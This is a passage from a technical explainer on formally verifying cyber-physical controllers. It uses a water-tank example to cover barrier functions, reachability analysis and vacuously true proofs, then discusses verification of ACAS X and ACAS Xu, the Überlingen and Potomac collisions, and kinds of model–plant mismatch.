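The condition lets the margin shrink, but only slowly when it is small. With α(h) = γh, the margin can't shrink faster than γ times its current value per second, so after t seconds it is at least h(0)·e^(−γt), which gets smaller but never reaches zero. If a run starts on the edge, where h = 0, the condition becomes h′ ≥ 0 and the margin can't become negative. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that this condition on the edge is necessary and sufficient for a system to stay in the set, if the slope of h is not zero there. Outside the safe set, h is negative, so h′ must be positive and the controller drives the system back.

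In the tank the margin is the free space, h = m − x, and the plant gives h′ = −f, so the barrier condition is f ≤ γ(m − x). With γ = 1/ε this is exactly the limit that the tank's controller obeys. But the barrier theorem assumes that the command is a function of the current state at every instant, while the formula for KeYmaera X includes the delay, t ≤ ε. Suppose ε is one second and γ = 2, which the barrier theorem also allows. At 9.5 litres the controller may then let in one litre per second. If it keeps reducing the flow as the level rises, the tank never overflows. If it holds the flow for a full second, the level reaches 10.5 litres. An engineer who uses the barrier theorem on a computer therefore has to account for the delay separately.

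Ames and colleagues use the inequality as a filter that corrects another controller's commands while the machine runs. At each moment, a small optimisation takes the command that the other controller proposes and finds the closest one that satisfies the inequality. With γ = 1 and a volume of 9.5 litres, the filter reduces a request for one litre per second to 0.5 and leaves a request for 0.3 unchanged. Because the filter uses F to calculate h′, the plant model is part of the working machine as well as the proof.

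Finding h is the hard part, and it needs knowledge of the plant too. Consider a car heading for a wall at distance d with speed v. The obvious margin, h = d, does not work, since its rate of change is −v whatever the brakes do at that instant, and by the time d is small it is too late to stop. A better margin subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b),

where b is the strongest braking that the car can achieve. Full braking keeps this h exactly constant, so a suitable command always exists. At 20 metres per second with b = 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. On a wet road with b = 4 it needs 50. A car that is 30 metres from the wall then has a margin of +5 metres according to the certificate and −20 in reality. Here the mistake about the plant is already in h, before anyone calculates a rate of change.

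### Reachability analysis

A third way to prove safety is to calculate where the system can go. The computer starts with a set of possible states, uses the plant's equations to work out a set that contains every state the system can reach a short time later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the model is safe for the period the calculation covers.

The enclosures are nearly always larger than the set of states the system can reach. Engineers accept this because if an enclosure contains no unsafe state, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, since the system may never reach that state.

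Suppose the tank's controller acts every second and always lets in half the permitted flow, 0.5 × (10 − x). If the level starts at x, a second later it is x + 0.5 × (10 − x). Suppose also that the level starts between 8 and 9 litres. A crude program works out the range of each part of this formula separately and adds the ranges. The flow is between 0.5 and 1, so the program's range for the next level is 8.5 to 10 litres.

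| Time | Levels the tank can really have | Crude enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 9 | 8 to 9 |
| After 1 second | 9 to 9.5 | 8.5 to 10 |
| After 2 seconds | 9.5 to 9.75 | 8.5 to 10.75 |

After two seconds the enclosure includes an overflow that can't happen. The crude program combined the highest level with the flow for the lowest level, although both depend on the same x. In a longer calculation such errors compound, because each step starts from the enlarged result of the previous one.

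A Taylor model reduces this problem. It stores a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error. If x₀ is the starting level, the level is 5 + 0.5x₀ after one second and 7.5 + 0.25x₀ after two. The program substitutes the range 8 to 9 for x₀ only at the end and gets 9.5 to 9.75, which is exact. For equations with sines, divisions or products of many variables, no polynomial is exact, and the error interval grows from step to step.

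Most reachability calculations cover a limited period, but sometimes they show that a system will stay within a range indefinitely. If the tank starts anywhere between 8 and 10 litres, the same controller leaves it between 9 and 10 a second later. Because the new range lies inside the old one, the level will also be between 8 and 10 after every later second. The range from 8 to 10 is therefore an invariant, and the calculation has found it without anybody proposing it first.

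The computation needed rises steeply with the number of variables. A program that divides the range of each variable into 100 parts has 100 cells for one variable, 10,000 for two and a trillion for six. Methods that store enclosures instead of cells avoid this growth, but their enclosures get looser as variables are added. A box around a thin, slanting region contains mostly states the system can't reach, and each extra variable adds another direction in which the region can slant.

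In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a difficult controller, one that does not follow a fixed formula. Ten times a second, the controller predicts the next few moves, scores them with a cost function and improves them in a few small steps of gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. Le and colleagues treat each improvement step as a movement of the system, so the computer encloses the controller's unfinished calculation together with the physical state. They tested this on two models over five seconds of operation.

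| | Quadcopter moving in a vertical plane | Cart balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|
| Physical variables | 6 | 4 |
| Improvement steps per control cycle | 5 | 8 |
| Starting positions | A square 0.02 millimetres wide | A line 0.1 millimetres long |
| Computing time on one processor core | 4,237 seconds (71 minutes) | 19,570 seconds (5 hours 26 minutes) |

Le and colleagues aimed to verify that each system ends up in a small box around its target. Without their technique for limiting the growth of the error intervals, the enclosures became too large to verify anything. The cart took longer than the quadcopter, although it has fewer variables, because its controller plans further ahead with more complicated equations. One of its gradients is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. The tiny starting sets are a severe limitation, since no one can place a quadcopter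 to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Covering the positions from which a real quadcopter takes off would require an enormous number of such calculations. Le and colleagues present the work as a first step and call for simpler cost functions and controllers that are easier to verify.

Their example is harder than most, because ordinary controllers do not contain an optimisation. Linear plant equations are also much easier to handle, because a linear step turns a box into a slanted box whose corners a computer can calculate directly. Developers of verification tools compare their tools every year on shared problems. Geretti et al. (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Nonlinear Dynamics*, report on five tools and seven problems with nonlinear equations. Three of the problems also involve jumps. KeYmaera X took part alongside tools that compute enclosures. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) on linear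 equations covers two tools and eight problems. Neither report ranks the tools, and the reason given in the linear report is the variety of the problems.

### Choosing between them

| | Deductive proof | Barrier functions | Reachability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person supplies | The model and often the invariant | The model and the function, or a form for the computer to search | The model, a starting set and a time limit |
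| Where the plant enters | The step that solves or differentiates its equations | The rate of change of B or h | Every time step |
| What comes out | A checkable proof for all time | An inequality for all time, which can also correct commands | A series of sets, usually for a limited time |
| What limits the size | Finding invariants, and arithmetic | Finding the function | Growing enclosures |

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe the main trade-off between reachability analysis and invariants. Reachability analysis is highly automatic but can be imprecise when equations are nonlinear or the system switches between modes. An invariant covers all time, but finding one usually takes human insight.

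None of these methods has a fixed limit on the number of variables it can handle. Once someone has found h, checking one inequality during operation takes little computation, and Ames and colleagues list applications to cars, groups of robots, quadrotors and walking robots. Deductive proofs can leave quantities as symbols where reachability tools need numbers. The theorem about the tank holds for every capacity m and every delay ε, so an engineer who fits a larger tank does not have to redo the proof. This generality is one reason researchers chose KeYmaera X for aircraft collision avoidance, where a proof has to cover a wide range of speeds and climb rates.

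### Proofs that hold for the wrong reason

All three methods prove something about every run of a model. A modeller who accidentally removes the dangerous runs therefore still gets a true theorem about the model. Logicians call a statement vacuously true if it holds only because it applies to nothing, as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" does.

The tank shows how easily this happens. Remove the controller's careful limit and let it choose any flow up to one litre per second, whatever the level. This controller is unsafe, because a tank with 9.5 litres overflows after half a second. Now add x ≤ m to the conditions after the &, next to x ≥ 0:

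{x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ x ≤ m ∧ t ≤ ε}.

KeYmaera X will prove this model safe. Starting from 9.5 litres at full flow, the model runs for half a second until the level is exactly 10. No more time can then pass while f is positive, because the condition would become false. The model can stop there or choose a smaller flow, but none of its runs include what happens in a real tank, where the pipe stays open and the water overflows.

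The added condition is true of real tanks, since a ten-litre tank can't contain more than ten litres. The error comes from combining it with x′ = f. When a real tank is full and water still flows in, the level stays at m, so x′ is zero but f is not. The model can't represent this, so its runs stop there and leave out the overflow. The condition x ≥ 0 also cuts runs short, but this is harmless because no overflow is left out.

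*Lecture Notes on Events & Delays* (Platzer, 2013) gives an example in which a similar condition hides a fault in a controller. A ping-pong paddle is supposed to keep a bouncing ball below a height of 5 by hitting it downwards when it is between 4 and 5. To make sure that the controller doesn't miss the ball, the modeller adds "height ≤ 5" to the conditions on the ball's motion. The safety formula becomes provable, but only because the model has no runs in which the ball rises above 5. Platzer comments that "physics is unpleasantly non-negotiable" and then lets the ball fly above 5 as well, while still making sure that the controller acts when it gets there. The formula is then false, because the paddle can hit the ball downwards at height 5 and, before the ball has moved, hit it again and send it up. Any simulation with a second hit would have shown this fault. If the controller acts only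 when the ball is rising, the formula can be proved with a better invariant, even though the ball is free to rise above 5 in the model.

Contradictory constraints have the same effect. Suppose the tank's pump can't run slower than 0.5 litres per second, and the modeller changes the limits on the flow to 0.5 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, with ε = 1 second. At 9.8 litres, f would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.2. No flow satisfies both limits, so the test discards every attempt to continue from that level. The remaining runs never take the level above 10 litres, so all of them are safe. The real pump keeps running, and the tank overflows 0.4 seconds later. A contradiction in the precondition is worse, because the formula then holds for every program and every safety property.

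The other methods can also certify a controller that causes an overflow if the model excludes overflowing states. Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem covers only runs that stay within a set of states the modeller chooses. If that set is 0 ≤ x ≤ m, it contains no overflowing state, so the constant function B = −1 meets all the theorem's conditions for any controller. A reachability tool that trims its enclosures to the permitted states will cut the crude enclosure of 8.5 to 10.75 litres down to 8.5 to 10 and report no overflow. That result happens to be correct here, but the tool would also report no overflow for a controller that causes one.

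Engineers can test for such faults by deleting the controller's limits and trying the proof again. With x ≤ m among the conditions, the tank is provably safe even at a flow of a thousand litres per second, so the controller contributes nothing to the result. Another sign of a fault is a proof that x stays below m without using x′ = f.

Differential dynamic logic can also express the missing runs directly. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one. A modeller can therefore try to prove that the model always permits some flow, and that for each permitted flow it has a run that lasts the full ε seconds. The pump model fails the first check at 9.8 litres. The model with x ≤ m fails the second at 9.5 litres with a flow of one litre per second. The original, correct model also fails the second check when the tank is nearly empty and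 the controller drains it, because of the condition x ≥ 0. The second check finds both places where time stops in the model, and a person who knows about water has to decide which of them matters.

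## Aircraft collision avoidance: what was proved and under which assumptions

Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop the first such system, TCAS, in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions, and later began work on a successor, ACAS X. Researchers have applied deductive proof and reachability analysis to ACAS X. Their results depend on assumptions about pilots, other aircraft and the system itself, and some of those assumptions were false in two real collisions.

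### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X runs on one aircraft, the ownship, and tracks another, the intruder. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The intruder must therefore stay out of a puck-shaped region around the ownship, 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet thick. ACAS X has 16 advisories, all about vertical speed, and never directs the pilot to turn. The mildest advisories limit the climb or descent rate to 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest require a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. There is also a "clear of conflict" message and one for encounters with several intruders.

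ACAS X bases its advice on a table computed in advance. Its designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They gave a near mid-air collision a large negative value and an advisory a small negative one, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. For each state in a grid, a computer then calculated the average total value that would follow from each advisory, and these averages are the scores in the table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state, interpolates between the nearest entries and, with some additional rules, chooses the advisory with the highest score.

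A good average score does not imply that a safety property holds, because an advisory that leaves a tiny chance of a collision can score higher than a safer one that interrupts pilots more often.

### Where an advisory is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, could not verify the table directly, because it divides the possible states into 29,212,664 regions. They therefore set it aside at first and worked out, for each advisory, where the intruder has to be for the advisory to prevent a near mid-air collision. Their full model makes six assumptions:

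- Seen from above, the velocity of the two aircraft relative to each other stays constant.
- The intruder's vertical speed stays constant.
- The pilot starts to comply within a set delay, which is 5 seconds for a first advisory and 3 seconds for a stronger one that follows it.
- She then accelerates towards the required vertical speed at g/4 or more (g/3 for a stronger advisory), where g is the acceleration due to gravity.
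- Until she complies, the ownship may accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit, usually g/2.
- There is only one intruder.

All six assumptions belong to K, Zave and Jackson's symbol for domain knowledge. The delays and accelerations come from the design of ACAS X, but they appear in the proof as symbols without fixed values, like the capacity of the tank.

Many flights comply with an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, since the pilot may respond early or late and may climb faster than required. Jeannin and colleagues consider the one that gains the least height, which they call the nominal trajectory. During the pilot's response delay, the ownship accelerates downwards as hard as the model allows. It then accelerates upwards at g/4 until it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, and continues at that speed. Every other flight that complies is never below this one.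 So if the intruder would pass below the puck on the nominal trajectory, it would do so on all of them.

The safe region follows from this by school mechanics. Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, h its height relative to the ownship, and s the speed at which the two approach each other. Let v be the ownship's present climb rate, V the required one and a the pilot's minimum acceleration. If the intruder is in level flight, the pilot responds at once and there is time to reach the required climb rate, the advisory is safe when

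h < V·(r − 500)/s − (V − v)²/(2a) − 100.

The fraction (r − 500)/s is the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, so the first term is the height the ownship would gain in that time at the full climb rate. The second term subtracts the height it doesn't gain because it needs time to reach that rate, and the 100 is half the puck's thickness.

Take two aircraft that are flying level at the same height and approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second, or about 590 knots. The required climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and g/4 is about 8 feet per second squared. The assumption about the pilot's behaviour before she complies then makes a large difference to how far away the intruder has to be:

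| What the model allows the pilot to do | Time until the ownship is 100 feet above the intruder | Distance the intruder must be beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Comply at once | 5.6 seconds | 6,100 feet |
| Fly level for 5 seconds, then comply | 10.6 seconds | 11,100 feet |
| Accelerate downwards at g/2 for 5 seconds, then comply | 44.7 seconds | 45,200 feet |

The last distance is longer than the seven nautical miles (42,500 feet) that Jeannin and colleagues give as the upper end for typical encounters. They say it may be unrealistic to assume that the pilot accelerates at g/2 during the delay, but this assumption lets the proof cover a pilot who was starting a descent when the advisory came.

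The theorem proved in KeYmaera X states that no near mid-air collision occurs if the intruder starts in the safe region of the current advisory and every later advisory is also safe when ACAS X issues it. The safe region is the invariant of the proof. It also covers periods without an advisory, when the model lets the system display "clear of conflict" only if some advisory would still be safe after the system's delay and the pilot's.

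Encounters in three dimensions reduce to head-on ones because the first assumption, constant relative velocity, means that the intruder follows a straight line relative to the ownship. If this line passes 300 feet to one side, it cuts through a puck of radius 500 feet along a chord that extends √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet either way from its midpoint, so the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a puck of radius 400 feet. If the line passes more than 500 feet away, there is no danger at any height. A turn by either aircraft would bend the line, and the reduction would fail.

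### Comparing the table with the theorem

Jeannin and colleagues then checked version 13 of the ACAS X table, which stores scores for about 648 billion states. Each state is a combination of relative height, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory, distance, closing speed and angle. The check took about eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core computers. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed their condition and some other advisory satisfied it. They applied the "safe" condition only to the states where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", about 196 billion by their count, and found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples, depending on the delay and acceleration they assumed.

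In one case, the ownship is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, and is descending at 25 feet per second. The horizontal distance between them shrinks by 200 feet per second, so they pass after 20 seconds. If neither pilot reacts, the ownship climbs 660 feet in that time while the intruder descends 500, so the ownship passes 560 feet above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after about four seconds, 68 feet above her starting height. When the aircraft pass, the intruder is 100 feet above that starting height, so only 32 feet separate them.

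That pilot would have been safer without the advice, unless ACAS X corrected it in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already changing it. Many of the 15 billion cases are less alarming, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows. When the researchers tried counterexamples in the full system, later advisories resolved many but not all of them. The designers regarded the resolved ones as false alarms, since almost any first advisory is acceptable if the other aircraft is far enough away.

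Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem with a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. To check this, they take the lowest and highest positions the ownship could have reached when the next advisory takes effect. They try the strongest advisory in the same direction from the lowest position, and the strongest in the opposite direction from the highest. The theorem also assumes that the pilot does not overdo the first advisory, because a pilot who climbs far too fast may be unable to reverse in time. Typical limits are an acceleration of g/2 and a climb rate of 10,000 feet per minute.

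A run of this model continues past an advisory's time limit only if the system can find another safeable advisory. Jeannin and colleagues expected that it always could, but they had not proved it. If it could not, the run would stop there, as in the tank model that left out the overflow, and the theorem would not cover what happened next.

The second check covered all 648 billion states and found far fewer counterexamples. The table gives their number in millions for each combination of assumptions. The columns show when the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories.

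| Limit on acceleration before the pilot complies | 0 and 1 seconds | 1 and 2 seconds | 3 and 5 seconds | 5 and 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 266.3 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| g/6 | 310.0 | 117.2 | 101.4 | 164.9 |
| g/3 | 353.2 | 138.6 | 277.7 | 544.7 |
| g/2 | 398.9 | 163.6 | 668.8 | 898.7 |

In the top row, the count falls as the pilot gets slower because it includes only states where some other advisory would have passed, and a slower pilot has fewer such alternatives. The smallest count therefore does not mark the safest situation. Between 11.0 and 14.2 billion further states had no advisory that passed, including some where the aircraft are already inside each other's puck. The counts are also not probabilities, because the designers spaced the grid unevenly and many of its states hardly ever occur.

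In a typical case from the last column, two aircraft are both descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally, and closing at only 90 feet per second. The ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the table's advisory is to keep descending. The strongest descent ACAS X can command, 2,500 feet per minute, is not enough to get clear, and a reversal would take effect too late. "Do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" would have been safeable from the start. Jeannin and colleagues passed such cases to the designers as test encounters.

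The theorems give conditions that are sufficient for safety but may not be necessary, so a counterexample also does not always indicate danger. Jeannin and colleagues describe an intruder well above the ownship, exactly over the edge of the puck and moving away. This case fails the condition for a climb advisory, although only an infinite acceleration could bring the two aircraft together.

The check could also miss unsafe advisories. It assumed that the system knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft, but real sensors have errors. It also covered only the grid points, and real encounters nearly always fall between them. Suppose that three advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 9 at one grid point and 0, 10 and 9 at the next. Halfway between, interpolation gives 5, 5 and 9, so the system issues C, although it would issue A at the first point and B at the second. Even if A and B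 had both passed the check, C might be unsafe. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They proved the theorems about the safe regions, but not that ACAS X always stays within them.

### Überlingen and the intruder that manoeuvres

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS. The airliner's TCAS told its crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's earlier instruction to descend. The cargo crew also descended, as their TCAS had instructed.

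Neither aircraft had ACAS X, but the accident is a good test of the assumptions. The assumption that the pilot complies was false for the airliner. The cargo plane's pilots did comply, but the theorems of Jeannin and colleagues also assume that the intruder's vertical speed is constant, and the airliner's was not. The theorems would therefore have applied to neither aircraft, even with a flawless table. In a circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that a crew's reluctance to depart from an air traffic control clearance could reduce or cancel the protection of TCAS.

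Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed the assumption about the intruder. They modelled the encounter as a game in which the ownship and the intruder each choose an acceleration, and the intruder's vertical acceleration can take any value up to a limit c. In one model, the intruder can also change the horizontal closing speed within limits, as it would by turning. A confused pilot who is not trying to crash can still choose the same manoeuvre as a hostile one.

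The formula still has the shape P → [α]Q, but α is now a game. The formula means that from every starting state that satisfies P, the ownship has a strategy for avoiding a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does. The ownship has to choose its acceleration before it knows the intruder's. Cleaveland and colleagues proved this for single advisories that last indefinitely, for advisories with a time limit, and for sequences of advisories. The intruder can manoeuvre vertically in their models of sequences, but horizontally only in a model with a single advisory.

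The new theorem assumes less about the intruder, but in one respect it also guarantees less. Jeannin and colleagues showed that every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids the collision, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues showed only that some response always does. If the intruder climbs too, the pilot may have to do more than the minimum the advisory requires. The ownship must also be able to out-manoeuvre the intruder, so c must be small compared with the ownship's own limit. No strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the ownship can learn c from the intruder's aircraft type.

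The game model could have covered the airliner's descent at Überlingen from the cargo crew's side, provided that the descent stayed within the bound c and the encounter began in a safe region. It would not have helped the airliner, because the airliner's crew followed a different instruction from the one the winning strategy would have given.

### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It directs the aircraft to turn instead of climbing or descending, and has five possible outputs: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right and clear of conflict. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Its lookup table was so large that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. The system selects a network based on its previous command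 and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.

These networks became a standard test for neural network verification methods. Guy Katz and colleagues published such a method in 2017 and used it to prove properties of individual networks. One property is, roughly, that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This covers a single calculation by a single network, so it does not establish that the turn is sharp enough or that another network won't command the opposite turn a second later. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it is a fact about S, and R cannot follow from it without a K that describes how aircraft move.

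Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. Their assumptions favoured the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and changes only its heading, once a second.
- It turns at exactly the commanded rate, without delay.
- The sensors are perfect.

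A safety proof that assumes accurate sensors and prompt responses may not carry over to real flight, where conditions can be worse. The same assumptions are useful for finding faults, because a collision that occurs under them can't be blamed on a noisy sensor or a slow response.

The method first rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. Each network takes only five numbers, so a computer can run it on every rounded input that matters. The second step is backward reachability analysis. The computer starts with all the states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height. It calculates where they could have been one second earlier under each command, keeps the states in which the networks would have issued that command, and repeats. If it gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles),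 where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a near mid-air collision. If every path ends before that, the rounded system is safe.

According to Bak and Tran, the sets are exact because the equations are linear during each second, so a path that the method finds is a real run of the rounded system. With a coarse grid, the unsafe states fell into about 1.27 million pieces, and the first collision usually appeared within a minute. When they replayed the path on the original networks without rounding, the collision still happened.

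In one case a fast intruder approached, and the networks commanded a turn as soon as it came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. They were more worried by a case in which the intruder was overtaking. The ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into the intruder's way. In a third case, which lasted 159 seconds, the command changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. The direction was practically the same, but the network's input had jumped, and Bak and Tran suspect that this caused the failure.

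They then proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds between 0 and 1,200. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise. For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and they found a collision in the original system at 964.1.

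The successful proof covers only the rounded system, not the original networks. An engineer could make the proof apply to the aircraft by installing the rounding there, which is Lee's idea of making the thing fit the model. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, cross the 1,000-foot width of the puck in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques can extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the starting sets.

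For comparison, random simulation found about 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million encounters when the aircraft stayed at equal height, and 0.07 per batch when they were changing height relative to each other. The fastest ownship in any simulated collision at equal height flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 882. Simulation would therefore have exposed the fault but not its extent. Engineers also use simulation to compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without a system, but a system that reduces the total can still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. The networks were an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so their collisions are not evidence that later versions have the same faults.

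### Washington, January 2025

A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For collision avoidance, one limit of this domain is height above the ground.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 64 people on the airliner and all three on the helicopter, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The airliner had a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which can give two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory alerts pilots to another aircraft, and they are not supposed to manoeuvre on that alone. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend, which pilots are trained to follow immediately.

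Wagner (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the Board, that the airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but never a resolution advisory. TCAS does not issue resolution advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground when the aircraft is climbing or below 900 feet when it is descending, a limit its designers accepted to reduce nuisance alerts. The airliner was below that limit. Wagner concluded that TCAS had worked as designed.

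ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, has the same limits, so the theorems about ACAS X would not have covered this flight either. The model of Jeannin and colleagues allows the system to issue no advisory only while a safe one remains available. Below 900 feet a descending aircraft has none available, because the system will not issue one. The model also leaves out the ground. Its heights, like those in the version 13 table, are all relative to the other aircraft. A proof for an aircraft on final approach would need the height above the runway as another variable, and the advisory "descend at 1,500 feet per minute" could be unsafe even when it avoided the other aircraft.

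The Board's investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment. With ACAS Xa on the airliner, the traffic advisory came eight seconds earlier. When they also lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 per cent. Simulating ACAS Xr, a developmental version for helicopters, on the helicopter alone reduced the risk by more than half, with the airliner's TCAS unchanged. These simulations covered one kind of encounter and do not show how often the lower limit would produce unnecessary commands during ordinary landings, which the existing limit was meant to prevent.

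The NTSB (2026) therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lowering the limits for both kinds of advisory in ACAS Xa is feasible and, if it is safe, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry collision avoidance equipment. It also recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft of this kind, retrofit it to existing ones, and require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the standard for it exists. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists eight safety issues, including several beyond equipment, such as the design of the helicopter routes near the airport, the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and controllers' workload.

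RTCA, the organisation that writes the American standards for such equipment, set up a team to study changes to the alerts. NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* describes an exercise that collected pilots' opinions on the changes, using scenarios with a proposed 500-foot limit for resolution advisories. Congress considered a bill, the ALERT Act, that would require the FAA to carry out the feasibility evaluation. The NTSB objected that the bill did not fully implement its recommendations, because a rulemaking committee would only consider the results. The Board wanted the FAA to require lower limits if the evaluation showed they were safe.

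## What happens when the machine departs from the model

The aircraft over Überlingen and the Potomac did things that the theorems about ACAS X do not cover. Most departures from a model are much smaller. No two aircraft keep an exactly constant relative velocity, and no valve delivers exactly the flow that a controller sets. Engineers call any difference between how the model and the plant behave a model–plant mismatch. Strictly, even a tiny mismatch that the model doesn't allow for makes premise 2 false, so the certificate no longer applies. How much goes wrong depends on the kind of mismatch as well as its size.

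### Six kinds of mismatch

Suppose the ten-litre tank holds 9.5 litres, its controller acts every second, and its pipe carries at most one litre per second in either direction. If the controller always sets the highest flow its rule permits, the level in the model rises to exactly 10 litres and stays there.

| Kind of mismatch | Example in the tank | What the level does |
|---|---|---|
| Outside disturbance | Rain adds 0.1 litres per second | Rises to 10.1 litres and stays there |
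| Wrong parameter | The valve passes 1.2 times the flow the controller sets | Reaches 10.1 litres, then settles at 10 |
| Omitted dynamics | The valve carries out every command one second late | Swings between 9 and 11 litres for ever |
| Delay | The controller misses one action, so a flow of 0.5 lasts two seconds | Reaches 10.5 litres, then returns to 10 |
| Sensor error | The float reads 0.3 litres too low | Rises to 10.3 litres and stays there |
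| Computer fault | One wrong bit in memory turns a level of 9.5 into 3.1 | Reaches 10.5 litres, then returns to 10 |

An outside disturbance happens whatever the controller does. A wrong parameter is a wrong number in an equation of the right form, and its effect depends on the command. Omitted dynamics are parts of the plant that change over time but have no variable in the model, such as the position of the valve. When the tank with the late valve holds 9.5 litres, the valve is still carrying out the previous command of one litre per second. The level therefore rises to 10.5, then moves to 11, 10.5, 9.5, 9, 9.5 and 10.5 again, although nothing outside the tank is causing the swings.

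For the computer fault, suppose the computer stores the level in tenths of a litre. A level of 9.5 litres is then stored as 95, which is 1011111 in binary. If the first digit changes to 0, the stored number becomes 31, and the rule would allow 6.9 litres per second, the rate for a level of 3.1 litres. Only half a litre would overflow, because the width of the pipe limits the flow.

Mismatches of the same kind can do limited or unlimited damage. A float that reads 0.3 litres too low causes an overflow of at most 0.3 litres. If the float sticks at 9.5 litres, the controller adds half a litre every second until somebody turns it off.

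### A margin for the rain

After one second of rain the level is 10.1 litres. The rule then permits a flow of at most (10 − 10.1)/1 = −0.1, so the controller drains 0.1 litres per second, exactly as much as the rain adds. For any constant inflow δ, a controller that uses its full allowance takes the level from x to

x + ((m − x)/ε + δ)·ε = m + δε

after one cycle, so the tank ends up over-full by δε. The error doesn't build up, because the controller measures the level again in every cycle. A controller that calculated the level from its own past commands would be wrong by another 0.1 litres every second.

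An engineer who can assume that the inflow never exceeds δ can restore the proof. She changes the plant equation to x′ = f + w, where w is the inflow and 0 ≤ w ≤ δ, and tightens the rule to

f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ.

After t seconds the level is x + (f + w)·t. Since f + w is now at most (m − x)/ε and t is at most ε, the level can't exceed m. At 9.5 litres the controller may let in 0.4 litres per second instead of 0.5, which leaves room for up to 0.1 litres per second of rain.

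The new rule also requires the pump to be strong enough. When the tank is full, the flow must be −δ or less, but the pipe drains at most one litre per second. If δ is 1.5, no flow satisfies both limits once the level is above 9.5 litres. KeYmaera X would still prove the formula, but only vacuously, and the real tank would overflow.

Similar changes work for other mismatches, as long as the size of the mismatch has a limit. Each one makes the model allow more behaviour and restricts the controller further. If the controller may be a second late, the engineer sets ε to 2, which lowers the permitted flow at 9.5 litres to 0.25. If the float may read up to 0.3 litres too low, she adds 0.3 to every reading. If the valve may pass up to 1.2 times the set flow, she divides the limit on filling by 1.2.

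### Barrier functions with disturbances

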